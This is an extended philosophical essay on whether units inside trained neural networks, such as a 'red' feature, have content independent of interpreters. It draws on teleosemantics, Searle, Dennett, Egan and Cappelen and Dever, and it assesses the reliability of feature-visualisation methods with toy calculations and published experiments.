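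History matters less in Shea's account. As Landau and Keren summarise it, he accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they can acquire it once Swampman acts, learns from feedback and settles into successful patterns of behaviour. For Shea, a system's functions are outcomes that it produces robustly across varied circumstances and that some process, such as natural selection or learning with feedback, has stabilised because of their consequences. A state gets its content from the correlations, or in some cases the structural correspondences, that help explain how the system achieves those outcomes.

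A trained image classifier can therefore have functions without having ancestors. The lucky network acquires no functions through learning while its weights stay fixed, though further training might soon give it some. Landau and Keren see Shea's account as a way to apply teleosemantics to artificial systems, and it is the version that best fits the red unit.

### What gradient descent selects for

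The disjunction problem also arises in interpretability research. Suppose a direction in a network activates for pictures of horses, and also for a picture of a cow at night. A method that looks for correlations will describe the direction as representing horses or cows at night. But the direction may represent only horses, and misrepresent the cow as one. Some philosophers and researchers have concluded that correlations in a trained network can't distinguish these cases, and have proposed the teleosemantic remedy of asking what training optimised the direction to do.

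Networks usually learn by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers in the training data. In the simplest case, those answers are labels that people wrote. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Unlike in natural selection, no variants compete, and the process is closer to the learning that Dretske and Shea accept as a source of functions. The philosopher Rosa Cao describes a related proposal, that a trait's function is what selection pressure pushes it to do, and notes the analogy with the loss in machine learning.

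A toy unit with two inputs shows what this pressure can and can't do. The inputs are the redness of a patch, *x*, and the redness of its surroundings, *z*. The unit's activation is *a* = *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*z*, and both weights start at 0. The target *y* is 1 for a patch on a fire engine and 0 for any other patch, and the loss is ½(*a* − *y*)². The slope of the loss is (*a* − *y*)*x* for the first weight and (*a* − *y*)*z* for the second.

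If every training picture shows an engine (*x* = 1) or a lawn (*x* = 0) in daylight, *z* is always 0. The first weight rises towards 1. The slope for the second weight is 0 at every step, however large the error, so that weight never changes. The trained unit's activation is 1 for the engine, 0 for the lawn, and 1 for the white wall under the red lamp, where *x* and *z* are both 1. Training neither encouraged nor discouraged that last response. Given this training history, *reddish patch* and *red paint* are equally good accounts of what the unit is for.

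With the wall added to the training data and given a target of 0, the loss can reach zero only if *w*₁ is 1 and *w*₂ is −1, so the unit learns to subtract the redness of the surroundings. It still outputs 1 for an engine under the same lamp, where *x* = 2 and *z* = 1. This history counts against *reddish patch* as the unit's content, since training pushed the unit to respond differently to the patch on the wall and the equally red patch on the engine in daylight.

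Separating red surfaces from typically red objects would require different pictures, such as unripe strawberries or yellow fire engines, with labels that make the difference affect the loss. If a classifier's training images contain no writing, training neither rewards nor penalises a response to the word "red". CLIP, however, is trained on captions, which use the same word for a colour and for its written name. This training may well have rewarded the unit that responds both to yellow and to the word "yellow", in which case its response to the word need not be an error.

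No set of pictures can completely rule out pixel values as the content. After the wall is added to the data, the toy unit still responds to a pattern in the pixels, though a more complicated one. On Neander's theory of vision, selection favoured a response to certain light because this was a means of responding to surfaces, and not the other way round, so the content is the surface. By the same reasoning, training favoured a response to the pixel pattern because this was a means of responding to the engine's paint. But that response was also a means of matching the labels. If the labellers mistook a red van for a fire engine, the loss was lower when the network repeated their mistake. *What the labellers call a fire engine* therefore remains a candidate for the content, and it fits a training history with such mistakes better than *fire engine* does.

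The labels also raise a doubt about whether the content is underived. Fodor objected to learning theories on the grounds that a pupil who learns to respond to dogs would also have responded to a fox, had one appeared during the lessons. He thought we have to mention what the teacher intended to say that the pupil learned *dog* and not *dog or fox*. If a unit's content depended in this way on what the labellers meant, it would be derived, like the meaning of "%". A defender can answer that the program uses the labels only as numbers, so the same labels from a random generator would have trained the same unit. On this answer, the unit's content doesn't depend on human intentions, but it is left undetermined for any kind of picture that training never included.

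Dretske once hoped to close such gaps by requiring that a creature always be able to learn new signs of the same thing, so that its state could not represent just a finite list of signs. Barry Loewer pointed out that the list is complete when the creature dies, because it stops learning. The same objection applies to a network whose weights are fixed after training, because it can no longer learn new signs.

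Another difficulty is that the loss scores the network's output, not the individual unit. Critics of the proposal about horses observe that a network could recognise every object perfectly with units that respond to odd mixtures, such as horses, dark cows and submarines, if later layers combined them well. In the toy example, the unit's activation was the output, so training shaped it directly. In a deep network, how training shapes a unit depends on what later layers do with its activation, so a unit that responds to both red things and cows might be doing what training shaped it to do.

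Some teleosemanticists would accept that content can be indeterminate. David Papineau thinks it is in animals that don't have separate beliefs and desires. If he is right, the toy unit trained only in daylight could be about something red without being definitely about either patches or paint. This indeterminacy would result from its training and wouldn't depend on who examined it, so an analyst who chose the label "red surface" would add precision that the content lacks. Frances Egan goes much further and treats content itself as part of the theorist's interpretation.

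### Error as bad prediction

Others who discuss the horse and the cow doubt that error depends on history at all. They propose that a response is mistaken if it leads to bad predictions. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night expects to see a horse when they switch on a torch. If they instead thought a brown coat and a black-and-white one equally likely, *horse or cow at night* would accurately describe their state, and they would have made no mistake. This standard also covers distinctions that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as that between a star and a comet. Under it, the lucky network has the same content as its trained twin.

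The idea works well for a network that continues videos. Suppose the red unit is active for the wall, and in the next frame someone replaces the red lamp with a white one. If the network draws a red wall because the unit is active, it has made an error that anyone can check against the real frame. If it draws a white wall, the activity more plausibly represents reddish light than red paint. Researchers can change the activation to test whether the drawing depends on it.

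An image classifier makes no such prediction. It may give the wall a high score for "fire engine", but this error in the output doesn't show that the unit was wrong. The unit may have responded correctly to reddish pixel values, and later layers may have given its response too much weight. We can't say that the unit was wrong without already knowing what it was for.

Language models learn to predict the next word of a text. Suppose a character in a story wrongly calls a green, unripe strawberry red. A model that predicts the word "red" at that point predicts the text correctly, even though the strawberry is green. If good prediction is the only standard of correctness, the features behind that prediction are more plausibly about what people write than about the colour of fruit.

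## Content assigned by an interpreter

John Searle holds that a chip contains voltages, and that nothing in it is a number, a symbol or a step in a program until someone treats it as one. If he is right, the red unit has an activation of 9 only because someone interprets the voltages that way. He therefore rejects an assumption made by philosophers who explain content by causes or training. They assume that a network has units with activations, and then try to say what makes an activation about something.

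### Whether a chip computes by itself

Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, starts from the fact that engineers could build a computer out of almost anything. He cites other writers' examples of logic gates worked by cats straining at leashes and of pigeons pecking out the steps of a program. Nobody could build a carburettor out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer only needs states that someone can count as 0s and 1s.

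Searle concludes that, on the textbook definition, everything is a computer. He argues that the molecules in a wall move in so many ways that some pattern in their movements matches the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time. A big enough wall would run every program, including the network with the red unit. He also concludes that whether something computes always depends on an observer, because symbols are not a physical feature like mass. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996), a critical reply, separates his doubt that the machine has any symbols from his better-known claim that running a program isn't enough to give its symbols meaning.

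The usual reply is that the wall matches the program only because someone picks the match afterwards. Suppose the wall passes through three states. An interpreter can declare that the first is a picture of a fire engine, the second an activation of 9 and the third the answer "fire engine". But the program also specifies what happens for a picture of a lawn, and nothing in the wall corresponds to that. If the wall's molecules had started out differently, there is no reason to think they would have gone on to the states the interpreter needs. In the chip, by contrast, different pixel voltages would have caused a different voltage at the unit. On this view, a system performs a computation only if its states cause one another as the program specifies, and would have done so for other inputs.

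Searle accepts that under a stricter definition of this kind, walls would probably no longer count as running WordStar. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* reconstructs his claim about observers as depending on his claim that anything can count as a computer. On that reading, the stricter definition would undermine both claims. But Searle thinks the claim about observers survives, because someone still has to decide which physical state counts as a 1.

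Which logical function a gate computes depends on how an observer interprets its voltages. Suppose each of a gate's two inputs is at 4 or 7 volts, and its output is at 7 volts when both inputs are and at 4 volts otherwise. The gate computes AND if 7 volts stands for "true", and OR if 4 volts does.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 7 volts counts as 1 | If 4 volts counts as 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
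| 7, 7 | 7 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 7, 4 | 4 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 4, 7 | 4 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 4, 4 | 4 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The gate computes "and" if 7 volts represents 1, and "or" if 4 volts represents 1. The voltages don't determine which interpretation is correct. But no choice of labels makes the gate compute "exclusive or", because that function gives 1 for two of the four input pairs, while the gate outputs 7 volts for one pair and 4 volts for the other three. The observer can therefore choose only among the few computations that the gate's causal structure allows.

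The choice of labels makes little difference to the red unit. Under other labels, its activation for a fire engine might not be 9, but the same voltage would still rise for fire engines and stay low for lawns, and the same training would have produced that response. A theory that bases content on causes or history can apply to this physical state whatever number anyone assigns to it. So Searle may be right that the 9 is an observer's description, but it doesn't follow that an observer has to supply the content.

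### Patterns that nobody has to notice

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, accepts that interpreters pick out patterns but denies that this makes the patterns unreal. In his example, a program prints pictures made of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars, and the program adds random errors. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars and a list of the errors can take far fewer. If nine dots are wrong, for instance, the list takes 90 bits, ten for each dot, and the rule adds a little more. If random errors affect half the dots, the rule saves nothing, and Dennett hesitates to say that the picture still has the pattern, even though the same program printed it.

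By this standard, a pattern is real if the data have a description shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". The bars would still be there if nobody saw them, or if people received the dots as a string of letters and digits and didn't notice the bars. Dennett still ties patterns loosely to observers, because he thinks a pattern is by definition something an observer could recognise.

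Giving every picture its own name doesn't shorten the descriptions, because naming every possible 900-bit picture would require names 900 bits long. Similarly, an analyst's label such as "red" shortens the description of a unit only if there is a rule for applying the word that isn't just a list of the pictures that activate the unit.

The analyst ran 1,000 photographs through the network, and a hundred of them gave the red feature's unit an activation above 5. An ideal code that uses only this proportion needs about 469 bits to specify which hundred. If the sender and the receiver both know which photographs have reddish pixel values, the code needs only about 220 bits. The figure is about 224 for red surfaces, 325 for typically red objects, and 467 for the word "red". These figures leave out the bits needed to state each rule for sorting the photographs. Those would easily exceed the two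 bits that the word saves, but the other three rules save much more.

*Active for reddish pixels* and *active for red surfaces* are therefore both good candidates for real patterns, but they differ in which cases count as errors. The white wall under the red lamp fits the rule about pixels but is an exception to the rule about surfaces. A difference of four bits is a poor reason to prefer one rule to the other. The philosopher James McAllister raised a similar problem for science in general. He criticised the view that data contain many patterns while the world contains relatively few phenomena, objecting that its defenders had no coherent way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon.

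Prediction may distinguish the two rules better than compression does. Dennett cares about patterns largely because they make prediction possible. A feature for red should therefore let an analyst predict how strongly the unit will activate on new pictures, such as one of a red car under green light, and what the network will do as a result.

Even a rule that predicts well describes only a correlation, and a correlation can't misrepresent anything. Dennett is mainly interested in beliefs, which he finds in the behaviour of a whole agent interpreted as having beliefs and aims. Applied to the fruit sorter, this approach might justify saying that the machine takes a dyed plum to be ripe, but it wouldn't follow that one of its units has the content *ripe*.

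Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account supports, and proposes judging the interpretation instead of the data. On this proposal, a system has a pattern to a high degree if a short program can work out the interpretation from the system's physical states. This also gives a reason to dismiss Searle's example of a wall that runs WordStar. A program that found WordStar in the wall's molecules would have to list which state stands for which step, and the list would grow with the length of the run. By contrast, a short rule can turn a chip's voltages into activations.

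The observer who recognises a pattern also doesn't have to be an analyst. In *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, Gładziejewski (2025) argues that people build their internal models of the world by extracting real patterns from what they sense. If training does something similar in a network, later layers might pick out the pattern in the red unit's activations without a person's help.

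### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan grants that brains and networks have a mathematical structure that doesn't depend on interpreters, but she thinks content is not part of that structure. As Heemskerk (2025) reports in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, her "theory proper" of a system specifies the mathematical function it computes, the mechanism that computes it, and the outside conditions its states reliably correlate with in a normal environment. She holds that this is enough to explain why the system succeeds at its task and why it sometimes fails.

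Statements about what a state represents are part of what Egan calls the gloss, which helps readers connect the mathematics with their original question. Because readers are interested in faces, a neuroscientist may write that a brain area represents faces, even though its activity correlates equally well with two dots above a curved line.

The toy unit that learned to subtract the redness of a patch's surroundings fits her account well. An engineer who knows this function and the training pictures can explain the unit's correct answers and predict where it will fail. The engineer would seem to learn nothing more from being told that the unit also represents red paint.

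Egan argues that content must meet two conditions to explain anything. First, scientists must tell states apart partly by their content, so that a change of content would change the system. Second, a natural relation must fix the content, rather than a scientist's sense of what readers will find helpful. She thinks content in cognitive science meets neither condition. Heemskerk accepts both conditions but argues that content meets them in a 2017 study of face recognition in macaques by the neuroscientists Le Chang and Doris Tsao.

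Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces and described each face with 50 numbers. Half of the numbers described shape, such as the hairline and the width of the face, and half described appearance, such as the texture and hue of the skin. They showed monkeys faces generated from random values of these numbers and worked out which direction in the 50-dimensional space each cell responded to. They found that a cell combines a face with its direction by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products, which is also how an analyst reads activations along a direction. If a face had only two numbers, 3 for shape and 2 for appearance, a cell with the direction (1, 0) would respond with 3 and one with the direction (0, 1) would respond with 2.

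Shape cells were most common in one part of the face-processing system and appearance cells in another, but each part had some of both, so location doesn't define the two types. Heemskerk argues that the mathematics doesn't either, because both types perform the same operation. Chang and Tsao distinguish the types by their content, which is what the cells respond to in a face.

Egan could reply that multiplying by (1, 0) and multiplying by (0, 1) are different functions of the same face. Heemskerk answers that no mathematical principle explains the values of a cell's direction, and that explaining them requires mentioning the shape or appearance of real faces. This is true, but Egan's theory proper includes facts about which outside conditions go with a state, and she can use those facts to explain the values without calling anything content. The case against her therefore depends mostly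 on the second condition, and on whether something in the system picks out one of the many outside conditions that go with a state.

Heemskerk thinks the limits on what a system can encode and decode rule out alternative interpretations of its features. One of his examples is the made-up colour grue. A thing is grue if it is green and seen before 2040, or blue and seen after. Everything that has activated a detector for green would also fit the content *grue*. Neander points out that a detector for grue would need a clock, which a detector for green doesn't have.

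Heemskerk adds a limit on the output side. He holds that a state's content can include only what the rest of the system can recover from it. Suppose a neuron fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue. A researcher with a clock could use the neuron to detect grue. But if the next neurons respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50, the rest of the brain can't use the neuron to detect grue, because it can't tell the neuron's response to green from its response to blue.

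These limits don't depend on anyone's interests, and they rule out contents such as grue. They are less helpful for deciding whether a unit represents the color of the pixels or the color of the paint. If the red unit has an activation of 9 for both the fire engine and the wall, later layers receive the same 9 and can't distinguish the two unless other units carry information about the lighting. Heemskerk accepts some indeterminacy, as long as the content is precise enough for the explanation.

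He also concedes that Chang and Tsao mainly showed what researchers could decode. They could use about 200 cells to reconstruct the face a monkey had seen, but it is still a hypothesis that the monkey's brain reads the cells in the same way. Researchers who study artificial networks have an advantage here, since they can inspect the weights that determine how later layers use a unit.

Heemskerk concedes more to Egan than his conclusion suggests. He agrees that "face" is a gloss on these cells, because Chang and Tsao never define the term precisely, and he defends only their technical notions of shape and appearance. By the same reasoning, the toy unit's content might be *redder than its surroundings by a certain amount*, and the label "red" would be a gloss on that.

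### Training as an anchor

People interpret the numbers in a network's input and output layers as standing for things such as a height in centimetres. In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) accepts that these layers represent such things, but he sees no general justification for reading the units in between the same way. Physicists have modelled fluids with points on a grid, and the model's overall flow can represent a real one although nothing in a real fluid corresponds to the edges of the grid. Similarly, a network might represent its subject as a whole while its red unit stands for nothing in particular. Duede's claim concerns what the evidence supports in general, so good evidence about one unit could still justify an exception.

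Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, also begin with outputs, but they argue that a system's content depends on its history and surroundings, rather than on how users read its outputs or on what is inside the network. They compare looking for content inside the network, for instance by visualising features, to examining the chemistry of a banknote to find out why it is valuable, when its value comes from how people use it.

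Existing theories of this kind describe people. On Saul Kripke's account, a name refers to someone because others gave them the name and passed it on, each speaker intending to use it for the same person. A network doesn't name things this way and has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever keep the outline of Kripke's theory but replace the parts that apply only to humans. Their example is an invented network that scores loan applicants. They suggest that its output is about high risk because training rewarded it for matching cases that people had marked as high risk. They call this anchoring.

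They admit that it leaves several choices open. If a programmer wrongly marks three safe applicants as high risk, the output might be about high risk, or about *being high risk or one of those three*. The formula that scores the network in training also matters. Suppose the network gives a high-risk applicant a 0.001 probability of being high risk instead of 0.01. This raises the penalty by less than 2 per cent under one common formula, the Brier score, but by 50 per cent under another, log loss. If the network makes many extreme errors about bitcoin speculators, a theory that ties content to the Brier score may imply that the output means *high risk*, while one that ties content to log loss may imply that it means *high risk or a bitcoin speculator*.

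Cappelen and Dever propose choosing the theory that would give the network's interpreters the most knowledge. They adapt the idea from Timothy Williamson, who would maximise the knowledge of the speaker being interpreted. If a bank refuses all bitcoin speculators anyway, it learns more about its other applicants when the output means *high risk*. If the bank does lend to speculators, the broader meaning may give it more knowledge. Interpreters can still misread an output on this view, because its content depends on training and circumstances, but their needs help determine which of those facts count. Surprisingly, this means that identical copies of a network could differ in content at two banks with different lending policies.

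Anchoring could explain why an image network's answer "fire engine" is about fire engines, since people gave the training pictures that label. It doesn't explain why the red unit would be about red, because nobody labelled anything for that unit. Cappelen and Dever leave internal states for later work. An analyst could train a small classifier to sort the network's activations, using pictures that people had marked as red or not red. The classifier's output would then be anchored to red by the analyst's labels, not by the network's own training.

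A sceptic could drop content and treat an output only as evidence, as smoke is evidence of fire. Cappelen and Dever discuss this option for a network that detects stop signs, and reply that the network may be responding to some complicated property of pictures that happened to coincide with stop signs in training. Alterations too small for people to notice can change such a network's answers. We can call those answers errors only if the network's outputs are about stop signs, which a sceptic can't assume. Cappelen and Dever don't claim to refute the sceptic, who could still measure how often an activation of 9 goes with red surfaces and count the exceptions as a nuisance, not as mistakes by the unit.

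*Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, a conference abstract, raises a difficulty for any theory that ties a network's content to the outside world. Most networks learn from texts and photographs that people made, so their states may represent only how people represent things. The difficulty is more serious for text than for photographs, because a camera records light regardless of what the photographer believes.

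### If every interpreter vanished

Suppose that every analyst and user disappears, but a camera keeps sending pictures to the network and the unit's voltage still rises for fire engines. For Cappelen and Dever, whether the unit still has content depends on how interpreters' needs enter the theory. If those needs only help to choose a theory of content, the content could survive, just as mountains would keep their heights in metres if humanity died out, even though people chose the metre's length. If content depends on what current users do with the network, as the example of the two banks suggests, it would disappear with them.

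| Position | What would remain | Would the unit still be about red? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searle | Voltages, but no symbols or computation | No |
| The causal reply to Searle | A computation, within the limits set by the causal structure | The reply doesn't say, since it concerns computation and not content |
| Dennett | Any pattern that shortens a description of the unit's activity | The pattern would be real, but several patterns may fit, and a pattern alone is not content |
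| Egan | The mathematical function, the mechanism and the link with red things | No, because content was part of the gloss |
| Heemskerk | Whatever later layers can recover from the unit | It could keep a content, though probably a more technical one than "red" |
| Cappelen and Dever | The history of training that anchored the outputs | Unsettled, since their proposal covers outputs and may depend on current users |

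## How feature visualisation turns a unit into a picture

So far, the analyst has found out what activates the red unit by running photographs through the network and choosing a word for what the most activating ones share. Feature visualisation instead uses the network's weights to compute a new picture that activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. This seems to leave less to the analyst, who still makes choices in computing the picture, some of which affect its colour. A vivid red picture therefore doesn't by itself show that the unit is about red independently of anyone's interpretation.

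### From noise to a picture

Activation maximisation, the standard way to visualise a feature, looks for the picture that most strongly activates a chosen unit. It changes the picture while keeping the trained network's weights fixed. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the goal as *x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*). Here *x* is the list of pixel values, *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation, and "arg max" means the *x* that makes *a*(*x*) largest. A program searches for *x*\* in four steps.

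1. Fill a picture with random noise.
2. Run the picture through the network and compute the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels. The gradient lists how fast the activation would rise or fall if each pixel value increased slightly.
3. Move every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the activation.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new picture, and repeat many times.

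Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, took 2,560 steps for most of their pictures.

Suppose a picture has a single pixel, with red, green and blue values *r*, *g* and *b* between 0 and 1, and the unit's activation is 2*r* − *g* − *b*. The gradient is (2, −1, −1) whatever the pixel's colour. The search starts at mid-grey, (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the activation is 0. Adding a tenth of the gradient gives (0.7, 0.4, 0.4), a dull red with an activation of 0.6. After five steps the pixel reaches (1, 0, 0), the purest red the file can record, and the activation is 2.

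The training images may have shown tomatoes and bricks, none of them nearly that red. A tomato pixel of (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) gives the unit an activation of only 1.3. The picture is vivid because the program searched for the colour that activates the unit most, and that colour lies at the edge of the possible range.

### Why analysts constrain the picture

This simple procedure works badly on a real network. Olah and colleagues report that it produces noise and fine patterns that make no sense to people, although the network responds to them strongly. They don't fully understand why, but they think an important cause is layers that skip positions or pool neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

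Researchers therefore usually add a penalty and maximise *a*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*). *R*(*x*) measures how far the picture departs from some standard, such as smoothness, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the activation. In the one-pixel example, *R* could be the squared distance from mid-grey, (*r* − ½)² + (*g* − ½)² + (*b* − ½)². The best pixel then has a red value of ½ + 1/λ, and green and blue values of ½ − 1/(2λ). If λ is 4, this is (0.75, 0.375, 0.375), a muted red. If λ is 10, it is (0.6, 0.45, 0.45), close to grey. The vividness of the picture therefore depends on the analyst's choice of λ, even though the unit is the same.

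Most penalties researchers use concern neighbouring pixels. One common penalty grows with the differences between them, and blurring the picture at every step has a similar effect. Both suppress fine noise, but they also discourage real edges, which is a drawback if the unit is a curve detector.

Another remedy is to transform the picture randomly before each step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again slightly. A pattern that activates the unit only when every pixel is in the right place then loses its effect, but a large red patch keeps it.

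The strongest constraint is a learned prior, such as a second network trained to generate realistic images. The program searches only among images that this generator can produce. The results look most like photographs, but Olah and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which features of an image came from the network under study and which came from the prior. If a generator's training images showed red mostly on fire engines, it might add wheels and ladders to the picture for a unit that responds to any red patch.

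These remedies raise the question of why meaningless noise isn't the better guide to what the red unit is about, given that it activates the unit more strongly than any fire engine does. Olah and colleagues compare such patterns to cheating, because the patterns activate units in ways that don't occur in real life. This is much like the causal theorist's restriction to normal conditions, and the justification is similar, since training shaped the unit's response to photographs, which never included the noise. That is a good reason to prefer natural-looking pictures, but it doesn't determine which penalty to use or how large λ should be.

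### How the choice of coordinates affects hue

A program can represent the picture with numbers other than pixel values and adjust those instead. The choice of numbers is called the parametrisation. Olah and colleagues represent a picture as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and scale the waves so that the fine ones don't dominate.

In photographs, the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, since a bright area usually has high values for all three. Olah and colleagues measured these correlations in the training images and also switched to colour coordinates that are uncorrelated.

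The one-pixel unit shows how this can affect hue. A step in the new coordinates has the same effect as multiplying the gradient by the table of variances and correlations before changing the pixel. Suppose each channel has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.8 between red and green and between green and blue, and it is 0.6 between red and blue. (These figures are invented.) The gradient (2, −1, −1) then becomes:

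- red: 2 × 1 − 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.6
- green: 2 × 0.8 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.2
- blue: 2 × 0.6 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.6

Adding half of this to mid-grey gives (0.8, 0.4, 0.2), a brownish orange. The direct step gave (0.7, 0.4, 0.4), a dull red. Both steps raise the same unit's activation.

If the search continues, both versions end at (1, 0, 0), so in this example the coordinates affect only a search that stops early. Real searches do stop early. Olah and colleagues found that their pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially. A real unit may also have many separate peaks, and the coordinates can change which one the search climbs. Olah and colleagues say that decorrelation leads to quite different pictures, and that it is hard to tell whether it only speeds up the search or also constrains the result. They don't measure how much it shifts the hues. The effect may be small for a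 unit whose picture is clearly red, but it would matter more to an analyst using the picture to decide between "red" and "orange".

### Photographs from a dataset

The older alternative is to collect the photographs that activate the unit most. This needs no penalty to make the images look natural, because photographs already do. An analyst can also inspect photographs that activate the unit moderately or hardly at all, while optimisation usually produces only extreme examples.

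The result depends on the collection, however. If a unit responds to red and the only red things in the collection are fire engines, the analyst will see a row of fire engines and may label the unit a fire engine detector. Adding photographs of tomatoes would change the row without changing the network. Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation works better here because it separates what causes a unit's activity from what merely accompanies the cause. An image optimised from noise should include a ladder only if ladders raise the unit's activation.

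A short list of photographs can also leave out part of what a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit that responds to flowers, although no flower appears in the nine photographs that activate it most. The optimised pictures partly reveal this response. Another unit's top nine photographs all show human faces, but the unit also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion.

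### Whether networks process the pictures like photographs

A synthetic picture could activate a unit through different processing in the earlier layers than photographs do. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for this in Inception V1, an image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They visualised units in its last layer, where each unit corresponds to one class. If a visualisation for "aeroplane" shows what the network uses to recognise aeroplanes, it should activate the earlier layers in much the same way as photographs of aeroplanes do.

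To compare two pictures, Geirhos and colleagues ranked a layer's activations for each picture and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical agreement between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the agreement between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, visualisations scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class, so the visualisation of an aeroplane was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third. These results come from ten randomly chosen classes, with ten visualisations for each.

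Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unfamiliar picture would score badly, using photographs from two other collections, one of which contains only objects outside the 1,000 classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs from them of the same kind of object were more similar to each other than the visualisations were to ordinary photographs. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain the result only if the visualisations differ much more from the network's training images than the photographs in these collections do.

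Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. Their evidence is strong for the method and network they tested, but weaker for a colour unit in an early layer, because there are few layers before it where the processing of visualisations and natural images could differ. A good score wouldn't have proved much. If every cow in the training data stood on grass, a unit that responds only to grass might have a realistic visualisation of a cow on grass, which would pass the test.

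Geirhos and colleagues also show that someone who can alter a network can make its visualisations depict almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect search finds only an input that gives the unit's highest or lowest activation. Geirhos and colleagues prove that this guarantees little about the unit's activation on other pictures. They assume that pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1, and that the analyst learns the inputs with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations. The analyst may then use any rule to predict the activation for every other input.

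A rule that always guesses halfway between the highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee better if the analyst knows only that the unit is part of a neural network. For any unit and any rule, there is another possible unit with exactly the same extremes for which the rule's prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some input. The analyst can't even be sure whether a new picture's activation will be nearer the highest or the lowest.

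The two toy units for fire engines show why. The redness of the patch, *x*, and the redness of its surroundings, *z*, both range from 0 to 1. The unit trained only in daylight has activation *x*, and the unit that discounts the red lamp has activation *x* − *z*, or 0 if that is negative.

| Picture | *x* | *z* | Unit trained in daylight | Unit that discounts the lamp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
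| Nothing red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red patch in neutral surroundings | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White wall under the red lamp | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two rows contain one input that gives both units their lowest activation and one that gives both their highest, so an analyst who had only those rows could not tell the units apart. But the white wall gives one unit its highest activation and the other its lowest, and it is the most important case for deciding whether a unit is about reddish pixels or red paint.

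The result still holds if the analyst also knows that the network's training minimised its loss, that the unit's activation is made up of straight-line pieces, or that the activation only rises as the inputs rise. Knowing a limit on how quickly the activation can change does help, if the limit is low enough. The extremes determine the unit completely if its activation is constant or a straight-line function of a single number, but the second case doesn't apply to pictures, which consist of many numbers.

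The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees, so it doesn't imply that analysts usually predict badly. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple functions, which training could plausibly produce, but they leave open how often it does. The theorem also assumes that the analyst sees only the extremes, whereas a real analyst can run more pictures through the network or inspect the weights. The same objection applies to a handful of top photographs, since two units can agree on all of them and differ elsewhere.

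### What people can predict from the pictures

Researchers can test on people whether visualisations help in practice. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants pictures that activate a unit of Inception V1 strongly and others that activate it weakly. Strictly, each unit was a channel, which applies the same weights at every position in the picture. The participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

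In an experiment with ten people, accuracy was 82 per cent with synthetic pictures made by the method of Olah and colleagues, 92 per cent with photographs, and close to chance without examples. Participants were also faster and more confident with photographs. A second experiment, with 23 people, found no significant difference between experts and lay participants, and photographs again helped both groups more.

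One could object that a test on photographs favours people who have just studied photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how units behave on natural images. The reply is reasonable, and it is stronger if a unit's content depends on training, because the training images were also photographs. However, the test was easy because it used photographs from opposite ends of the unit's range. It shows that people can tell strong cases from weak ones, but not that they know where the unit's response begins to fade.

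*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski et al., 2021) describes a harder task that bears directly on the claim that optimisation isolates causes. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a unit, each with a square hiding a different part, and had to pick the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face should be able to do this.

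The experiment had 323 participants, recruited online, and five conditions. Participants were about 67 per cent accurate with synthetic pictures, and between 66 and 67 per cent accurate with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. With no examples, they scored 60 per cent. A participant who always chose the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have scored about 63 per cent. Synthetic pictures therefore helped a little, but gave no measurable advantage over photographs in finding causes.

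Results varied a good deal between units. One of the easier units seemed to respond to yellow and black together, a combination visible in both the examples and the test photographs. Colour may be easier to pick out than many other properties. But hiding a square removes shape, texture and colour together, so success on this task doesn't show that a participant knew which of them mattered.

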